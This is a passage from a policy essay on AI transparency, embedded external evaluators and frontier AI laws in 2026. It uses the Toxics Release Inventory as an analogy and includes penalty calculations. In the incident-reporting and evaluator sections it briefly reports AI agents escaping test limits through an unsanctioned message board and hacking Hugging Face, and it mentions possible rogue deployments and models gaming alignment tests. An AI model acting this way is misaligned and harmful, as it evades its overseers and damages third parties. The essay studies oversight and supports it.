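Some of that fall was in the reported figures but not in actual pollution. *Phantom Reductions* (Poje and Horowitz, 1990), a study for the National Wildlife Federation, found that most of the largest reported decreases came from changes in reporting rules, estimation methods or output, not from pollution control. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the same improvement. It also found an unnatural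 pattern in the digits of the figures reported for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals.

A factory that uses slightly less of a chemical than the reporting threshold can also drop out of the inventory and look as if it had stopped polluting. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could explain up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same share applied to Meadows's national figure, the true fall would be 24 per cent (0.6 × 40) instead of 40. That is a rough guess from one state, but 24 per cent would still be a large fall for a law that only requires disclosure.

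There is decent evidence that publicity caused part of the real decline. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the first inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day it came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. However, Congress was also preparing binding limits on toxic air pollution, which it passed in 1990, so companies had another reason to clean up.

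The evidence for Meadows's other example is much weaker. In a group of otherwise identical houses, she writes, some had the electricity meter in the basement and others in the front hall, where people could watch it turn. The houses with the meter in the hall used 30 per cent less electricity. She cites no study for this. Her posthumous book *Thinking in Systems* (2008) places the houses near Amsterdam and gives the source as a story she heard at a conference in Denmark in 1973.

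Large trials have found effects about a tenth as big. The closest modern equivalent of a meter in the hall is a display of live electricity use. Britain's Energy Demand Research Project tested displays and other kinds of feedback in more than 60,000 households, and its final analysis (Raw and Ross, 2011) found that a smart meter with a display saved around 3 per cent. *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed trials covering about 600,000 American households and found that letters comparing a household's use with its neighbours' saved about 2 per cent. *Information Strategies and Energy Conservation Behavior* (Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio, 2013) pooled 156 field trials and found an average saving of 7.4 per cent, but only about 2 per cent in the most rigorous trials.

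Information changes behaviour more when it comes with an incentive. Jessoe and Rapson (2014), in *Knowledge Is (Less) Power*, raised the price of electricity for short periods in a randomised trial. Households that only faced the higher price cut their use by 0 to 7 per cent, while those that also had a display cut theirs by 8 to 22 per cent. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, similarly found that violations fell by 30 to 44 per cent at larger Massachusetts water suppliers after they had to mail customers reports on water quality. The water standards were already binding, and customers could see from the reports when a supplier had broken them.

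Meadows was right that information can change behaviour cheaply, but she overestimated how much it does alone. Its effects are largest where a price or a rule gives people a reason to respond. This is a problem for AI because there are still few binding rules for disclosure to support.

### Scorecards and incident reports

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the nearest thing AI has to a public inventory. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data, the compute they used and the results of their risk tests. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies for the 2025 edition, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. Still, Meta fell from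 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM scored 95. Nothing prevented the other companies from publishing as much as IBM, and a low score seems to have done them little harm.

The index also measures only whether a company discloses something. A developer can earn a point for publishing a risk assessment, whatever the risk.

Incident reports are a more direct signal. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the largest models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

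The public can't yet tell how well this works. California keeps the reports confidential and does not have to publish its first summary, which will be anonymized, until 2027. So nobody outside the agency can say how many incidents companies have reported, let alone how many they should have reported.

The Hugging Face breach shows how much reporting rules depend on the definition of an incident. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could argue either side of nearly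 every part of that definition, and the company is the first to judge whether it applies. Britain was less prepared. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the science committee was still asking the minister for AI what reporting requirements existed for such incidents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies write incident reports after something has gone wrong, and they choose what to include. Outside evaluators can look for problems earlier, but until recently they usually tested only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A model may do its worst damage inside the company long before release, such as by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the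 company's monitoring and procedures, which can't be assessed by testing the model. The Hugging Face breach arose during development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

The old contracts also gave companies control over what evaluators published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements, which required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing and kept the terms of the agreement confidential.

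In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outsiders the same sort of access employees have, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI soon afterwards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced embedded assessments with four organisations. The table compares the arrangements.

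| Evaluator | What it can see | What the company can do to its report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like" access to internal data, documents and staff | Require narrow redactions, but not veto the report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | Request redactions of confidential information; decline to confirm what employees said |
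| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests, for six weeks | Request redactions of non-public information; block results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, during training | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

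OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

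Even so, these terms are better than those of a year ago, when OpenAI could have blocked a report's publication. They will make people safer only if someone can understand the evidence, the company cannot shape it, and someone has the power to act on it.

### Understanding the evidence

Factory emissions are easy to interpret because everybody agrees that fewer tonnes of a poison are better, but AI has no comparable unit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Auditors need claims that evidence could prove wrong, and companies rarely make them.

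Skilled evaluators can find ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Much of the argument relied on a staff survey, and METR found that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A member of the public reading the report would almost certainly have missed these problems. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic planned to revise the report.

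The harder judgements remain uncertain even with good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, scores on the company's combined benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no change, while 2.9 would mean that a year of progress at the old rate now takes about four months.

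METR did this with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews. That is a very small effort for such an important question, and few people have the skills to add to it. If a law required embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, there would soon be too few qualified people to fill the positions.

### Control over what gets out

Companies can influence the evidence both by choosing what to share with evaluators and by redacting what the public sees. Anthropic redacted key evidence from the autumn assessment, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

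This right matters more than it may seem, because readers of a redacted report can't tell why something was removed. Companies redact commercial secrets as well as bad news, and the same information can be both. Details of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research would help its rivals, and they also show how close the company is to losing control of the process. If companies redacted only bad news, readers could treat every redaction as an admission, and companies would gain little from hiding things.

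Outside evaluators can correct a company's own account when they are able to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, thought that figure more likely too high than too low, and added that the true speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was true but would have misled most readers, and without METR nobody outside the company would have known.

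Earlier in the year, companies could avoid embarrassment even more easily, by silently withdrawing from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them robust against attempts to stop them. METR let each company leave at any point before the company approved the use of its private information, so if a fifth company had pulled out after seeing its results, readers would never have heard of it. METR also acknowledges that, because it needs good relations with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible or particularly relevant and set a high bar for contesting redactions.

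The current agreements close some of these gaps but open others. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The information most likely to go unpublished is an employee's casual remark that something looks wrong, because a company will hesitate to confirm such a remark formally and an outsider may have no other way to prove it.

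Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only on released models. By Apollo's reasoning, some of the worst risks arise in internal models. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a list of what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

A company's control over evaluators' access may matter more than its control over the text of their reports. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which examines whether models might act against users and whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If so, OpenAI would have no alarming conclusion to redact. Companies can also withhold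 access from governments. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute, although the two still work together.

Money and friendship can distort the results as well. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. Goodfire is a harder case. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz says its role looks a lot like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties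 would have to withdraw from an audit.

### The power to act

Even if an evaluator understands the evidence and publishes it in full, someone still has to act on it. Shareholders who learned about a company's pollution from the Toxics Release Inventory could sell their shares, and neighbours could complain to the factory. People who read that an AI company is improving its models twice as fast as before have no comparable response. They could stop using its products, but many customers would want to stay because the models are improving faster.

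Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges finds the comparison badly misleading, and rightly points out that a bank supervisor works for an agency with legal powers, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could only publish its disagreement and leave Anthropic to decide whether the models had crossed the threshold, whereas a bank supervisor with a similar finding could order the bank to respond.

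Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic in late November to ask for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, while accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne answered the same day that a fear of helping rivals justifies withholding the material from the public, but not from a committee that would read it in confidence. He gave the company until 11 December. His argument seems correct, though Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks. The argument applies even more strongly to a regulator with secure facilities and technical staff.

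Some invented numbers show why getting someone to act on a warning matters more than ending redactions. Suppose an evaluator has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a serious problem in time, the warning has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the company's edits, and the chance that anyone able to stop the company then does so is 20 per cent. The arrangement works 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 8 per cent of the time. Ending all redactions would raise this to 10 per cent, while doubling the chance that somebody acts would raise it to 16 per cent. In practice the two are linked, because an official who can read the full evidence is more likely to act on it. Still, most disputes over embedded evaluators so far have been about access and redaction.

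### Disclosure as a substitute for rules

Some critics think that disclosure is worse than useless because it takes the place of binding rules. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that legislators like it because it costs the government little and looks like action, even though people seldom read or use the disclosures. Gyges is more accusatory, writing that presenting METR as a check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight. A company with friendly evaluators on site can tell legislators that it is already being monitored.

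Experiments on climate policy suggest that this worry is realistic. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a "nudge", which enrolled households in green energy by default. The nudge seems to have given them hope of solving the problem without paying for it. The effect disappeared when the researchers disclosed how little the nudge would achieve and reduced the apparent cost of the tax. Disclosure is a different sort of policy, but the lesson probably carries over. For example, promising that information will cut electricity use by 30 per cent, when 2 or 3 is realistic, makes a price rise look unnecessary.

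Disclosure through the Toxics Release Inventory, however, helped to produce a rule. The inventory's first edition showed that American factories were releasing about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and supporters of the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments used that total to argue for binding limits.

AI legislators need the same help, and perhaps more of it. Nobody can write a sensible limit on automated AI research without knowing how much of the research is already automated, or enforce the limit without seeing inside the company. Cotra argues for publishing the evidence as well as evaluators' conclusions, because safety standards can't develop out of private judgement. Other researchers have to be able to check the reasoning and find where it fails. Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits, so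 at least one company that has adopted embedded evaluators is not openly offering them as a replacement for legislation. But Anthropic did not give Byrne the report, which makes the offer harder to trust.

Whether disclosure leads to rules or displaces them probably depends on who receives it. A public scorecard can embarrass a company, but embarrassment has had little effect on AI developers so far. Campaigners negotiating a disclosure law should therefore care less about how much the public sees than about whether a regulator receives the unredacted version and has the power to halt training or a release because of it. Giving the unredacted version only to a regulator would also remove most of the commercial objection, since rivals would never see it. Incident reports and outside audits are popular among experts, which ought to make such a law easier to pass.

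## Frontier AI laws, their penalties and the fight over who writes them

Most of the laws that bind frontier developers in December 2026 do not let regulators halt a dangerous release. They require companies to document how they manage risk, publish some of that documentation and report accidents. Meadows ranks rules fifth, one place above information flows, because incentives and punishments shape what people do with what they know. So far these laws produce a fair amount of information but provide for very little punishment.

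### What the law requires today

The European Union has the strictest law. Under its AI Act, every company that sells a general-purpose model has to document how the model works, give other businesses the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies whose models exceed the Act's compute threshold also have to test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on sale.

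The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Commission investigations often take years, so four months is too short to tell how strictly it will enforce the duties.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, according to the National Law Review. The text passed by the California Legislature also requires these companies to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Only the attorney general can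 seek penalties, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) puts the maximum at $1 million per violation.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before it passed, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and moved risk assessments of internal models out of public view. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. That change is a large part of why nobody can say for certain whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable.

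New York's RAISE Act went through much the same process. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed it that December in exchange for amendments, which she signed in March 2026. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. The amendments reduced these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final law also doesn't require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

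New York kept a rulemaking power that California lacks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. In California, a state department reviews the law every year and recommends updates, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them. Because AI changes so quickly, New York's rulemaking power may matter more than anything now in either statute.

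Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that carries the same penalties as New York's. The main difference, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), is that Illinois requires large developers to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Start | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
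| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025 | Fines possible since August 2026; none publicly known |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No penalty publicly known |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Not yet possible |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 | No audits due yet |

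There is a respectable case for such mild laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later, so it should be judged on what officials learn from it and how soon they act.

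### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three proposals that are more ambitious, but none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It gave the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violations carried a penalty of up to $10 million per day, with criminal liability for wilful ones, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety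 incident required no harm at all, whereas three of the four in SB 53 do require it.

Trahan released a revised outline in November, without Obernolte as a formal partner. It relies on independent organisations to check the companies and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would add a licensing rule that bars companies from releasing an advanced model until the government approves it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration's formal steps have been softer. An executive order in June asked developers to submit models voluntarily for a 30-day review (Obernolte and Trahan, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Bloomberg Government, 2026).

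The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any use, internal or external. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a minimum of human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. An emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, and most of the rest after 18 months.

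### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money complies when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the government catches and punishes it, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains by not complying.

Suppose a company has $12 billion in yearly revenue, or $1 billion a month. Its new model would raise revenue by a tenth, and it can launch the model a month early by skipping a safety test that its published framework promises. If all the extra revenue is profit, the gain, *G*, is $100 million. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so the company keeps $99 million even if the attorney general catches it every time. With a one-in-five chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter the company.

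The table applies the same sum to other rules.

| Rule | Cost to the company if the government acts | Chance of action above which complying pays |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| RAISE Act as first passed, later violation | $30 million | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $360 million | 28% |
| July FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 30 days | $300 million | 33% |
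| A power to block the model for three extra months | $400 million | 25% |

The tenfold penalty cuts that legislators and lobbyists argued over in California and New York hardly affect this decision, because the original penalties were also far too small. The EU's penalty avoids this problem because it grows with the size of the company.

SB 53 looks more effective when a duty costs little to meet. Writing a report might cost a company a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time, so a $1 million fine is enough to make compliance worthwhile. Executives also care about their reputations, and many prefer to obey the law. But the duties that matter most for safety are expensive, and the law also lets a company drop a promise it finds too costly. Each company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

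A power to block a release works differently from a fine because it takes away the gain. In the last row of the table, the company loses the $100 million it hoped to make in the early month and another $300 million over the three months' delay. The threat also grows with the value of the model, so legislators don't have to guess the right penalty in advance. But blocking a release requires a regulator who can recognise a dangerous model in time and is willing to anger a powerful company.

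Licensing reduces the need for detection because nobody can secretly sell a model to millions of people, so the chance of catching an unlicensed launch is close to 100 per cent. It also shifts the burden of proof to the company, which has to show that its model is safe before earning anything from it. However, licensing delays harmless models too. If the government reviewed 20 models a year for a month each, and 19 were harmless, the delay would cost their developers $1.9 billion at the earlier figure. That delay is worthwhile if the twentieth model would have caused a disaster and the reviewers can identify it. A release licence doesn't cover a model that a company uses only to build its successor, so the SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use is especially important.

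Liability can work without any inspector. Suppose that skipping the test gains a company $100 million but raises the chance of a $10 billion accident by 2 percentage points. The expected damage is $200 million, so a company that expects to pay in full will run the test. If victims can prove their case only 40 per cent of the time, the expected bill falls to $80 million and the company launches early. The wording of the law therefore matters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a *duty of care* in September. Such a duty generally requires a victim to show that the company was careless. The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions could be easier to prove.

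But no company can pay more than it has, a limit Steven Shavell described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company worth $1 trillion that caused a $10 trillion accident would pay at most a tenth of the cost. Liability therefore works well for ordinary harms, such as fraud or damage to another company's computers, but poorly for catastrophes. Companies have enough reason to be careful about those only if someone has the power to stop a model before it causes harm.

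### From promises to duties

In July 2023, before any of these laws existed, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included outside testing before release, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and public reports on what their models can do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

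In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies that made the commitments. They broke each commitment into specific questions and looked for public evidence that answered them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

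Those figures measure what the companies disclosed, so a company with good security can score zero if it kept quiet about it. This is quite plausible, since companies have sound reasons to keep security secret, but secrecy is a weaker excuse for gaps in public reporting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. The commitments carried no penalty, so critics could only complain.

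A comparable delay could now violate SB 53, which requires a report when a company deploys a new frontier model. In the most prominent accusation under the law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The case shows the trouble with enforcing promises that companies draft themselves. Clearer promises are easier to break, so the law gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

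The law's ban on misleading statements has a similar gap. Anthropic's public account of how much AI speeds up its research was true but misleading, which seems like something such a ban should discourage. But the final version of SB 53 exempts even false statements if a company made them reasonably and in good faith, so a prosecutor would have little basis for a case.

No one yet knows whether companies behave better under binding duties. The drop in the Foundation Model Transparency Index came four months after the EU's duties began, which is discouraging, but the index had new questions, the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, and SB 53 had not taken effect. A proper test would ask the same questions about the same companies before and after January 2026. Ziosi wants California to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents, to strengthen independent evaluation,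 and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The European experts surveyed in *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) also expected enforcement to matter more than a law's scope or technical details.

### Who may write the rules in the United States

In her essay, Meadows advises anyone who wants to understand a system's deepest problems to look at its rules "and to who has power over them". She ranked the power to change a system's structure fourth, above the rules. American politicians have spent much of the last two years fighting over who writes the rules for AI, through the question of *preemption*, the power of Congress to override state laws.

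The first attempt to stop states from enforcing their AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in President Trump's large budget bill, which the House of Representatives passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. The bill included no federal rules to replace the state laws. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly accepted a five-year version and then turned against it, partly over protections for children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

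Republican leaders tried again that November, seeking support to attach similar language to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A president can't repeal a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days.

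By 2026, supporters of overriding state AI laws were offering federal safety duties in return. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill with preemption. Trahan agreed, moved by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Many of its safety duties were copied from the state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. For anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the override would have covered the years that matter most.

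The offer drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to new state duties on the catastrophic risks that the bill covered. Scott Peters, a Democratic supporter, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The bill went to two House committees and stayed there. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that no AI bill had gone on to reach the House floor.

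Companies meanwhile wrote their own drafts. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic's draft became public in October through a leak to Politico. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had said it would revise the draft. In his November essay, which proposes speed limits and embedded evaluators, Amodei asks for considerably more than critics found in the draft.

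The industry also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour a single, light national standard. Meta committed about $65 million to committees for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

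Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. A campaign like that can influence other legislators regardless of the election result, because they learn that sponsoring an AI law could bring a multimillion-dollar campaign against them.

Despite the spending, Congress did not override state AI laws before the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats control of the next Congress. All three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In May 2025, a majority of the House was willing to override state AI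 laws for ten years without requiring anything of the companies.

States sometimes deny local governments the power to regulate AI. California's SB 53 prevents cities and counties from passing their own rules on the risks it covers. The law's supporters seem not to have objected, though most of them would oppose a federal law that overrode the state's.

### How Brussels postponed its own law

In Europe, the fight was over when the rules would start. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to delay these rules and those for general-purpose models by two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause.

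In November the Commission proposed a delay anyway, as part of a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The main reason it gave was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Ojanen and colleagues instead describe the package as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition. Both explanations could be true, since missing standards give a government that already wants a delay a good reason to propose it.

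The European Parliament backed its version of the delay on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. In May it agreed on dates with the member states. Most of the high-risk rules moved by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI inside products such as medical devices moved by a year, to August 2028.

Lobbying probably helped secure the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, calculated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, a third more than two years earlier. That figure covers all digital issues, not just the AI Act, so we can't tell from it how much was spent on lobbying for the delay. The majority of more than twelve to one also suggests that many members needed little persuading.

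Europe postponed its rules for hiring software but kept its duties on developers of the most capable models, although companies had asked for a pause on those too. For people worried about catastrophic risk, the delay was a smaller setback than the headlines implied.

### Control against content

In the United States, who controlled the AI rules mattered more than what the rules contained, and far more than the size of the fines. The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have blocked enforcement of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, however well they were written, and it was proposed before any of them was enacted. A Senate vote against the moratorium kept all three laws possible.

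But the laws that the vote saved are weak and have probably changed companies' behaviour only a little so far. Their larger effect has been on Congress. They gave federal legislators a text to copy and companies a reason to accept federal rules, because only Congress could replace several state laws with one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have already created what is essentially a national framework. This supports Meadows's order, since the power to make rules was valuable mostly for the better rules it might produce later.

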